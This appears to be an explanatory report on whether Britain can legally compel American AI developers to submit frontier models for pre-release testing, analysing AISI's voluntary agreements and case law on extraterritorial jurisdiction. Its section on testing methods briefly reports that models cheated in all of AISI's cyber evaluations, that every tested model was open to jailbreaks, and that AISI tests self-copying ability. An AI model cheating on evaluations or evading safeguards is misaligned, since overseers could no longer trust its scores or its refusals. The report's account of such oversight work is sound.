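# UK testing duties for American AI models: jurisdiction and overlap with US evaluation

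## Who tests frontier AI models for Britain today, and on what authority?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests leading AI models, often before their developers release them. It works by agreement with the developers, most of them American, because no British statute obliges them to hand over a model. Since 2023, ministers, parliamentary committees and outside groups have argued over whether Parliament should replace consent with a testing duty, a legal obligation on developers to submit a model for testing or give a public body the access it needs to test it.

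### Frontier models and where they come from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well across a wide range of text and tasks. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Here, "developer" means the company that trains the model, not the bank, hospital or software firm that uses it or builds it into a product.

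Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private, on servers they own or rent. A user in Leeds can therefore get answers from a model that runs in a data centre abroad and never enters the country. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. These models have tended to trail closed ones, though not by much. In tests of cyber skills, the AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

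Britain makes few frontier AI models. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, including open-weight ones. In evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table". He also said that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on its own frontier language model. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, but an American company owns it.

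### What testers do with a model

Pre-release testing means testing a model before the public or customers can use it. How much the testers learn depends heavily on what the developer lets them access.

In the simplest tests, testers send the model questions and tasks through an interface much like the one paying customers use, and score its responses. If the model can act as an agent, running code and using tools with little supervision, they place it in an isolated computer environment and test whether it can finish a long job, such as breaking into a practice network. These tests require little from the developer and don't involve moving the model's weights. But developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could explain it.

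Testers can separate those two cases if the developer gives them a version with the safeguards removed. They measure what the model can do when it does not refuse, then attack the ordinary version to find out how much effort it takes to get the same help. Both measurements are needed because a determined user may be able to reach abilities that the safeguards are meant to block. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that by the end of that year AISI had, by its own count, tested more than 30 frontier models and found every one still open to jailbreaks, which are techniques for overriding a model's safeguards.

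Access to the weights allows the deepest testing. With a copy on their own machines, testers can retrain the model slightly to see whether hidden abilities surface, or examine its internal activity, and the developer cannot see which questions they ask. But the weights are also the most valuable thing the developer owns, and a leak would give away the whole model. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a think tank paper on the market for AI assurance, mentions tools that give outsiders structured access to components of a model, including weights, so that they can examine part of it without taking a copy of the whole.

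Test results can be hard to interpret even with generous access to a model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model cheats, its score alone can mislead, so testers have to review the record of what it did. A law that granted "access" would therefore settle little unless it specified the kind of access and which records it covered.

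### AISI and its agreements

The government set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. When AISI issued its *Fourth progress report*, shortly before the follow-up summit in Seoul, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a later note on the report. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from a Washington think tank, attributes part of the companies' trust in AISI to its success in hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories.

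The AI Security Institute studies several kinds of risk. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on agents, capabilities in particular risk domains, safeguards, loss of human control, effects on society and open models. For loss of control, the institute tests whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself onto other computers. It also uses simplified simulations of the copying and of automated AI research.

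Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up the department, shared out its functions and gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet of July 2026. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office. The transfer moved AISI closer to the centre of government but gave it no legal powers.

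The only figure in circulation for AISI's annual budget is £80m. It appears in AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026), a news summary, beside an estimate of more than £2tn for annual AI spending worldwide. The first figure is 0.004% of the second, the same share that the head of MI6 quoted in December 2026, so the numbers are at least consistent. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120m that October but did not say over how many years, so the new annual budget can't be calculated.

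The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to frontier models through voluntary agreements. CEPA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having agreed to share frontier models for evaluation before deployment. The developers receive expert testing from a government-backed team. AISI gets an early look at upcoming models and shares what it learns with British officials, national security partners and, by its own account, the US government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) assesses the first three years favourably and credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before deployment.

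AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it one. It cannot insist on getting a version without safeguards, the model's weights or more time to finish testing. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues that AISI does not provide the protection a regulator would, because if it found a serious risk, it could only advise the developer to reduce it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes much the same criticism, and adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

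It is harder to say how much AISI's reliance on consent has hurt its testing in practice. It has tested more than 30 models, which is a respectable record for a body that can only ask. But consent can fail for reasons unrelated to AISI or the developer. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, a hold that ended after 17 days. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The mention of the US Government suggests that the companies' consent was not enough.

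AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. AISI and CAISI have tested some models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### The long argument over a British law

Doubts about the voluntary system emerged soon after it began. Developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to testing before deployment, but in 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI had been unable to access some of their models. Computer Weekly quoted the committee's chair, Greg Clark, who wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

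Labour came to power that year promising binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models. Its reply to the same committee, which SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises, accepted that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly and to put AISI on a statutory footing. The stated aim of the statutory footing was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, and it would not by itself give AISI the power to demand a model from them. Ministers under Keir Starmer drafted plans for compulsory tests before release but let the plans lapse.

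Burnham's government has so far left open whether to legislate. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary arrangement but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to the chair of the business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was promising to legislate wherever necessary, but the legal changes the Cabinet Office proposed then concerned cyber resilience and incident reporting.

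The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has been less patient. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee had heard about sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and the flagging of workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and it was most concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, rather than catastrophic risk. The report matters for testing because the committee concludes that the law gives developers too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, although those organisations are often in a worse position to spot or prevent a risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, which would place duties of due diligence on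 developers as well as deployers. For frontier models, this would usually shift responsibility to a company in another country.

The business committee approached the problem as a security issue. It opened its inquiry in October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, with AISI and senior officials on the final panel (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November and found ten gaps in Britain's framework. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. Related gaps are the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment.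 The committee wants access to models put into statute, and a regulator separate from AISI.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow bill on frontier safety but argues that AISI should stay out of enforcement, because regulatory duties would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. That worry is reasonable, since engineers may talk less freely to people who can fine their employer. But a separate regulator would still need someone to carry out the tests, and AISI is the obvious candidate, so developers might come to see the two as one body even if the statute kept them separate.

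The most recent contribution to the argument came from Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, in a speech at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers before release, because nobody can recall a model afterwards. She proposed that more developers, Chinese as well as American, agree to testing voluntarily, and did not back a legal duty to test. In the passages that appear in *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (ABC News, 2026), she expected regulation to lag behind the technology and urged her audience "not to wait to be compelled".

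The business committee wants more than consent, but its report notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and describes those firms as outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach". If that is right, a statutory power of access would be worth little against the companies it was meant for. Can Britain compel an American developer to submit a model that it trains and hosts abroad? And does Britain need to, if American agencies are already testing the same models?

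## Can Parliament impose duties on a company that builds its models abroad?

When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that most leading developers lie "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", it was discussing where those companies have their headquarters. It can hardly have meant that Parliament lacks the power to bind them, because the same report calls for statutory access to models and suggests that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Neither proposal would achieve much if it covered only companies based in Britain. The remark conflates two kinds of authority that lawyers distinguish.

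### Making a rule and carrying it out

Jurisdiction to make rules is a state's authority to apply its law to a person, thing or act. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to carry out that law by coercion, such as searching a building or seizing property, and it normally stops at the border. A state can therefore have authority to make a rule about conduct abroad without having authority to enforce it there. For example, British law makes torture a crime anywhere in the world, but a British constable can't arrest the torturer in another country unless that country agrees.

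The classic authority for the distinction is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1927. A French steamer had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected that international law gave Turkey no right to do so. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but that it has wide freedom to apply its laws to people and acts abroad unless a rule forbids it.

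If that is right, the committee's remark applies much more strongly to enforcing rules than to making them. Parliament can impose a duty under British law on a company that runs a data centre in Virginia, and a British court would treat a breach of that duty as unlawful, even though no British inspector can enter the data centre and demand to see a model. Whether anyone could collect a fine for the breach in the United States is a separate question.

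Britain's weakness may be more practical than legal. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks both the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. That is a good reason to doubt that a British law would change what American companies do, but it does not show that Parliament cannot pass one.

### The presumption against extraterritorial effect

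Parliament can legislate for conduct anywhere. The standard example, from the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, is a hypothetical Act that makes it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. The French police would ignore the Act, but an English court would have to apply it to any smoker who came before it.

Courts presume, however, that Parliament does not intend its statutes to apply outside the UK. In *KBR, Inc v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court based this presumption against extraterritorial effect on international law, which forbids a state to infringe another's sovereignty, and on comity, the restraint that states show each other out of mutual respect and in the expectation of similar treatment. Comity is not binding law, but British judges give it a good deal of weight because international law has no precise limits on how far a state may legislate.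 A foreign company can rely on the presumption without proving that the wider reading of a statute would breach international law.

Parliament can displace the presumption against extraterritorial effect by express words or by clear implication, for instance where a statute could not achieve its purpose if it stopped at the border. The presumption is weak, and may not apply at all, when the person abroad is a British national or a British company. Judges expect clearer language as the claim to jurisdiction becomes more ambitious, and they treat the impracticality of enforcement as a reason against a wide reading. Both points matter for a testing duty on foreign companies. The usual clause stating that an Act "extends to" the United Kingdom, or to England and Wales, does not displace the presumption, because it determines only which legal system the Act belongs to, not whose conduct it governs.

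### Two demands for documents held abroad

In KBR, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR Inc, an American engineering company. The subsidiary handed over some documents and said that any others were with its parent in the United States. The SFO insisted that officers of the parent attend a meeting in London in July 2017. When they did not immediately agree to produce the missing material, an official handed one of them a notice demanding it under threat of criminal penalties. The notice relied on the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets the SFO demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person".

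The lower court upheld the notice because it thought KBR Inc had a "sufficient connection" with Britain. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The 1987 Act has no express words about foreign companies, and since then Parliament had built a system of mutual legal assistance, under which Britain asks another state to obtain evidence and accepts limits on how investigators use it. The judges thought it improbable that Parliament had refined that system while leaving the SFO free to bypass it. They also refused to write a connection test into the Act, because its requirements were uncertain and setting such limits was Parliament's job. The officer's presence at the London meeting did not change the outcome.

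KBR Inc had never carried on business in Britain, and the court said that it was not deciding the case of a foreign company that does. Its reasoning may still help an American developer that sells subscriptions to British customers. The court pointed out that the Companies Act 1985 had expressly covered foreign companies carrying on business in Great Britain and that the SFO's statute had nothing similar. It took this as a sign that the SFO's power did not reach even those companies. There is therefore a considerable risk that a testing statute referring only to "any developer" would not cover the American developer.

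The Court of Appeal ruled for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024), which also involved BMW. The CMA suspected car makers of forming a cartel over the recycling of old vehicles. Under section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, it demanded documents from the two groups' British subsidiaries and their German parents. BMW's British company replied that it could not obtain its parent's documents. The parent refused to produce them, adding that even voluntary compliance might breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day that it did not comply.

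A joint judgment of the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal sided with the companies and called the CMA's reading of its power "aggressively extraterritorial". The Court of Appeal reversed that judgment, mainly because the cartel ban the CMA was investigating under already applied to companies with no presence in Britain if they put their agreement into effect there or intended to. The court reasoned that it would be odd for Parliament to ban such agreements but leave the regulator unable to demand papers that the companies kept offshore. Parliament had also not created a separate system for obtaining competition evidence from other countries, and by the time of the demands, refusing to answer carried a civil penalty rather than a criminal one.

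The Act also defines a "person" to include an "undertaking", a term from EU competition law for a whole economic unit, even if it consists of several companies. The British subsidiaries were therefore responsible for documents held anywhere in the group and could not argue that they had no control over their parent companies. KBR Inc also had British subsidiaries, but the SFO had no equivalent definition to rely on.

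These differences largely reconcile the two rulings, but not completely. The Court of Appeal relied heavily on the words "any person", although the Supreme Court had not been persuaded by the very similar "any other person". In *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority*, the companies asked the Supreme Court to decide whether section 26 applied abroad at all, but the court never decided the question, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands. *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, the CMA's public record of the case, shows that both companies withdrew their appeals in June 2025 and that the CMA cut BMW's penalty to zero.

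By then the CMA had finished the investigation. In April 2025 it fined car makers and trade bodies a total of £77.7m, after a settlement in which they admitted their part. It addressed the decision to British subsidiaries and to foreign parent companies, including Ford Motor Company and General Motors in the United States. The case strongly suggests that British law can reach a company with a foreign headquarters, but it is weak evidence about a developer that could leave the market, because these companies had large businesses in Britain to protect.

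### What a testing statute would have to say

Parliament has since written the CMA's power to demand information from abroad into the Competition Act. A section in force since January 2025, *Extra-territorial application of notices under sections 26 and 40ZD*, lets the CMA send a demand to a person outside the United Kingdom and require documents or information held outside it. The recipient must either be under investigation or have a "UK connection", which means only British nationality, habitual residence in Britain, incorporation in Britain, or carrying on business there. The digital markets part of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which governs the largest technology companies, is broader. It applies to persons outside the United Kingdom unless otherwise stated, although the CMA may send notices abroad only to listed classes of recipient.

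A testing statute could borrow most of this. It would need to state that the duty binds developers outside the United Kingdom and covers models, weights and records wherever they are. It would also need to define the link with Britain that brings a developer within the duty, because the Supreme Court has made clear that judges won't supply one. If Parliament wanted a London subsidiary to answer for its American parent, it would have to impose the duty on the whole corporate group, as competition law does. Otherwise the subsidiary could truthfully say that it doesn't control the model.

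Civil fines on an American developer would be easier to defend than the prosecution of its staff, and they would probably suit the purpose better. In an earlier case that the UK Supreme Court followed in KBR, Lord Phillips described a power to make foreigners abroad supply information, under threat of criminal punishment, as a startling breach of international law. The judges in KBR accepted that not every such power would be a breach, but they kept the strong presumption against reading one into a statute. The *Offences* provision of the digital markets law also excludes criminal liability under several of the law's sections for acts done abroad, unless the person is a British national, a habitual resident or a company incorporated in Britain. An American developer would fall outside all three categories.

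Parliament might create a testing duty and, in the same Act, a procedure for obtaining results from American agencies. A developer could then use the reasoning in KBR to argue that Parliament meant the regulator to get its evidence through those agencies, not by demanding it from the developer. The argument would fail if the Act stated plainly that the regulator may do either.

### What international law allows

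If an Act expressly covered companies abroad, a British court would apply it, but the United States could still object that Britain had no right to regulate the company. Few international lawyers would now rely solely on the most permissive reading of *Lotus*, under which the United States would have to find a rule that forbids the British law. The usual view is that a state needs a genuine connection with whatever it regulates, and that certain recognised grounds supply one. Four of these grounds could apply to a model that an American company trains and hosts in the United States.

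The most promising basis for jurisdiction is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including conduct that begins abroad and ends there. In the *Woodpulp* case, which the Court of Appeal discussed at length, producers in countries including Canada and the United States had fixed the prices they charged European customers. The European Court of Justice held that it didn't matter where they made the agreement, because they had carried it out in the common market, and it treated this as an ordinary use of territorial jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a model's services to users in Leeds is acting in Britain, even if the computing happens in Oregon.

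A duty to test models before release is difficult to justify on territorial grounds, because at that stage the developer has not supplied the model to anyone and has done all its work in America. Competition law offers a partial answer, since its ban on anticompetitive agreements covers those that the parties intend to carry out in Britain but have not yet carried out. Parliament could likewise apply the testing duty to models that a developer intends to supply to British users, which would give the duty a respectable territorial basis. That basis would not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratories, though such a model might be the most capable of all.

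The effects ground could fill that gap, because it covers conduct wholly abroad that has consequences at home. British governments used to dislike it. When American courts applied their competition law to foreign companies on this basis, Parliament passed a law to stop claimants from enforcing the resulting triple-damages awards in Britain. That attitude has since softened, and under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a likely "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on British trade is one way to link a digital activity to the United Kingdom. *U.K. antitrust regime revamp*, a guide to the Act by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the ban on anti-competitive agreements now extends to those carried out abroad with such effects. Britain would now find it awkward to object to the effects ground in principle.

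The argument for applying the effects doctrine to AI is that a model able to find weaknesses in hospital software endangers British hospitals wherever its servers are. But the effect may not be immediate. A price-fixing agreement raises prices by itself, whereas a model usually does harm because somebody misuses it, and before testing nobody may know whether it has the dangerous ability. The same effect would also be foreseeable in every country with hospitals, so if it were enough to give Britain jurisdiction, a hundred other states could demand their own tests too. The argument looks stronger for a model with many British users, or for one whose developer has measured a serious risk, than for frontier models in general.

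Nationality is a simpler ground for jurisdiction. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so a company incorporated in Britain could not escape a testing duty by renting computers in Texas. This could matter for London-based Google DeepMind, though much would depend on which company in the group trained the model and which one controls it. A statute aimed at "the developer" might give Google a reason to put training and control in an American company. Nationality gives Parliament little basis for regulating OpenAI or Anthropic, because having a British subsidiary doesn't make an American parent company British.

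The last ground is the protection of the state's own security. States have long punished foreigners for acts abroad that threaten their vital interests, such as espionage and counterfeiting their currency. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons, and AISI's remit is largely about security. But spies and counterfeiters deliberately target the state, while a developer releasing a general-purpose product does not. If the ground covered any product that an enemy might misuse, it would have almost no limit. It seems better suited to supporting a duty already based on territory than to justifying one alone.

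A duty would withstand all these objections if it covered only frontier models that developers supply, or intend to supply, to people in Britain. It would have a genuine connection with the country and a close parallel in competition law. The legal risk rises as the duty has less to do with British users and more to do with the developer's internal work in the United States.

### Comity, and the value of discretion

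Even a lawful claim of jurisdiction can be unwelcome to another government, which raises the issue of comity. In the BMW and Volkswagen case, the Court of Appeal addressed this by noting that the CMA had the power to demand documents but no duty to do so. The CMA could therefore hold back where a demand would offend another government. A regulator with the same discretion over AI could skip a test that an American agency had just carried out, or wait while the two governments settled a disagreement.

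A duty that automatically required every developer to test before every release would be inflexible. It would conflict with American policy whenever the two diverged, as they reportedly did during the September 2026 hold, when a British deadline would have required companies to defy a request from their own government. The UK Supreme Court warned in KBR that a law requiring conduct in a foreign state may breach international law if the conduct is illegal there. A White House request is not a law, so the September hold would not have fully raised that problem, but a binding American order would. Parliament could reduce the risk by letting the regulator decide when to require a test, or by allowing it to waive one. Developers would then have less certainty, and the regulator would face pressure to grant a waiver whenever the US government objected.

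### Documents, remote access and inspection

How far a duty intrudes on another state also depends on what the developer has to do. A demand for information is the easiest to justify, because the company collects its own test results, incident records or safety plans and sends them to London, and no British official acts in the United States. The BMW and Volkswagen ruling supports such a demand when the statute extends to companies abroad. But reports written by the developer are a poor substitute for testing, because outsiders would largely have to trust its choice of tests and its reading of the results.

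The law on remote access is less certain, and neither of the two cases dealt with it. In the mildest form of remote access, testers in London question the model through an ordinary account. That seems unlikely to infringe American sovereignty, since the company provides the access and the testers stay in London. The objection is that their commands run on machines in the United States, whose owner allows this only under threat of a penalty. Governments have argued about something similar in criminal investigations. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, to which both countries belong, lets investigators open data stored in another member state with the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person entitled to disclose it. Consent given to avoid a fine may not count as voluntary. The convention wasn't written for product testing, but the United States could reasonably cite it to support the objection.

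A careful statute would therefore require the developer to provide the access and punish refusal with a fine in Britain, but would not authorise officials to enter the developer's systems without permission. The same approach could cover a version of the model without its safeguards, or the records needed to check for cheating, provided that Parliament named them. A power to demand "documents" would be a weak basis for either. Requiring a developer to send a copy of the weights to Britain would legally resemble a demand for documents, but the developer would have to hand over far more and would have much better reasons to resist.

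British officials need another state's consent to inspect premises there. When the CMA defended its powers before the Court of Appeal, its barrister said it was "out of the question" that it would raid premises in another country. The European Commission had used the same words in 1997 about inspecting companies outside the Community. It sent those companies requests for information without penalties for refusal, or directed the request to a subsidiary inside the Community. The CMA's officers searched Volkswagen's premises in Britain but not abroad. To examine servers in an American data centre, British testers would need the company's cooperation and permission from the United States, under a standing agreement or for the particular visit. They could search a developer's London office under ordinary British powers, but they would be unlikely to find the model there.

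## Which links with Britain could bring an American model within a testing duty?

A testing Act would have to define the link between a foreign company and a British duty, because British judges won't invent one. Parliament could copy the links in existing laws on online safety and data protection, which apply to American companies that have British users, pose a risk to people in Britain, or have a British office. But these links describe services that are already running, and a testing duty is supposed to apply before release, when a new model has no users.

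### The wording of existing laws

The *Online Safety Act 2023* governs search engines and services on which users share content with each other, but only if they have "links with the United Kingdom". Under section 4, a service has such links if it has "a significant number of United Kingdom users", or if those users "form one of the target markets for the service", even if few have signed up so far. It also has them if individuals can use it in Britain and there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that its content puts people there at material risk of significant harm.

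None of these links depends on where the company or its servers are. Ofcom, the communications regulator, tells providers in *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) that the duties apply to linked services wherever in the world they are based. Section 4 doesn't put a figure on "significant", so the regulator has some discretion and a company near the threshold can't be sure whether it is covered.

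Data protection law has no such threshold. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or UK GDPR, is Britain's version of an EU law on personal data. Under Article 3(2), it applies to a company with no British base if the company handles data about people in Britain in connection with "the offering of goods or services" to them, whether paid or free, or "the monitoring of their behaviour" in Britain. The recitals to the EU original add that an accessible website isn't enough to show an offer. It must be apparent that the company envisages serving people in the territory.

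For companies with a British base, Article 3(1) covers data processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the United Kingdom, even if the processing happens elsewhere. An establishment can take many forms and need not be a company registered in Britain, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in the United Kingdom* points out, so a branch office could be enough.

A testing Act could adapt any of this wording, but the link based on risk would need the most rewriting. In the Online Safety Act, that link covers risks from what users post or what a search returns. A testing Act would have to cover risks from what a frontier model can do, such as helping someone break into a hospital's network.

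### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has spent more than four years disputing whether British law applies to it. It is incorporated in Delaware and has its main place of business in New York. Its software copies photographs of faces from the public internet and converts each face into a list of numbers. When a client uploads a picture, the system returns stored photographs of faces with similar numbers, with links to the pages they came from. In October 2022 the database held an estimated 20 billion images or more and was growing by about 75 million a day.

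The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed. In *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, found that the company had no office, servers or current clients in Britain. Its computers were in Virginia, and its clients were in the United States and other countries including Panama, Brazil and Mexico. It had offered a trial to a small number of British clients, who ran 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020.

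The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, because its clients used the database to do this. But in October 2023 it ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction. All the clients were doing law enforcement or national security work, mostly for foreign governments. One state can't regulate another's activities, and the tribunal concluded that Clearview's processing fell outside the law too.

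On 6 October 2025, three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*. They held that a private company doesn't acquire a foreign state's immunity by selling that state a service on commercial terms. Clearview had not claimed to be any government's servant or agent. An American developer that supplied a model only to US agencies would face the same difficulty if it claimed to be exempt from a British duty for that reason alone.

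The Upper Tribunal also read the link with Britain broadly. It held that Clearview's processing was "related to" monitoring even when another organisation did the monitoring. It also held that gathering and sorting the pictures could itself count as monitoring, though nobody at Clearview was watching anyone. The tribunal agreed with the regulator's comparison to a hotel that leaves a security camera running in its lobby, which is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever plays the recording, because the hotel made the recording so that somebody could play it.

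Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, relied on the KBR judgment to argue that because courts presume against extraterritorial effect, they should also read an extraterritorial provision as narrowly as its words allow. The Upper Tribunal rejected this. It held that once the legislature has expressly applied a law abroad, judges use the ordinary rules of interpretation to decide how far it goes, while assuming that the legislature meant to respect comity. This was nearly decisive, because Proops had conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words. The judges also refused to add an exception for trivial amounts of activity. They thought proportionality might matter when a tribunal considered the fine, but not when it decided whether the regulator had jurisdiction.

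The ruling is encouraging for anyone drafting a testing duty, since it suggests that courts would give a clearly worded link its natural meaning. It depends partly on the European origins of the GDPR, which the judges thought made British cases on British statutes less useful. But they gave much more weight to the express words, and a testing Act could also include express words.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction. That court listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December.

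*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the grounds of appeal as described by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case and so is not neutral. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone in Britain, that its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states. The charity argues that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview does its own monitoring. The dispute over clients' monitoring matters more for AI, because many developers reach the public through other companies. If Clearview wins on that point, a testing Act would need to name indirect suppliers, but the ruling would not show that Parliament lacks the power to cover them.

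*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argues an order to delete the data could end its business. This is probably because the company can't easily tell which faces are British. By its own estimate, only about 2% of its images carried data showing where the photograph was taken. A British rule can then affect the whole product. Testing raises a similar concern, since a developer usually offers one model in many countries and a delay for British tests could hold up the launch everywhere.

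Clearview had no British customers, but it already held photographs of people in Britain and details of their lives, so the case is not a precedent for regulating every foreign model. A new model in a Californian laboratory might harm people in Britain later, but it may have no comparable connection with them now. If the developer trained it on text about British people, data protection law might apply to that training, but this would be an odd reason to test whether the model can design a pathogen.

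### Getty Images v Stability AI

The first major British judgment on training a generative AI model shows the effect of a law that depends on where training takes place. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had reportedly trained the model on more than 12 million images scraped from Getty's websites, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

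Copyright law is territorial, so Getty's main claim required copying to have taken place in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that, by the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training or development there and dropped the claim. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing, possessing or dealing with an article that the defendant knows or should know is an infringing copy. Getty argued that Stability had done this by making the model available in Britain.

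The High Court judge, Joanna Smith, rejected that claim in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. She held that the model weights were not infringing copies of Getty's pictures, as Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. Getty won only on limited past trade mark infringement in images the model had produced. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending.

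The Getty Images v Stability AI case strongly suggests that a testing duty shouldn't depend on training in Britain. Even though Stability AI is a London company, it escaped the main copyright claim because nobody could show that it had trained the model in the country. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* attributes the judge's very narrow role to jurisdictional and evidentiary issues. A testing duty that depended on training in Britain would miss almost every American model, and a regulator might struggle to prove where training had happened, since the developer holds the records.

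Supply to Britain is a more useful link. The importation claim failed because of what the weights contained, not because they came from abroad, and the trade mark claim partly succeeded because of what the model produced. A British law can therefore apply to a foreign-trained model once it is available in Britain, if the law regulates something that happens there. The case does not settle whether Parliament can regulate an American developer, because the defendant was a British company.

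### Five ways a model might reach Britain, or not

The table below applies the links to five situations, assuming that Parliament has adapted the wording for AI models and stated that the duty covers companies abroad. "Use and risk" means the Online Safety Act's combination of possible use in Britain and reasonable grounds to believe there is a material risk of significant harm.

| Situation | British users or target market | Use and risk | British office or subsidiary |
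|---|---|---|---|
| Sold online to British users | Yes | Yes, if there is evidence of serious risk | Yes, if the office helps build or sell the model |
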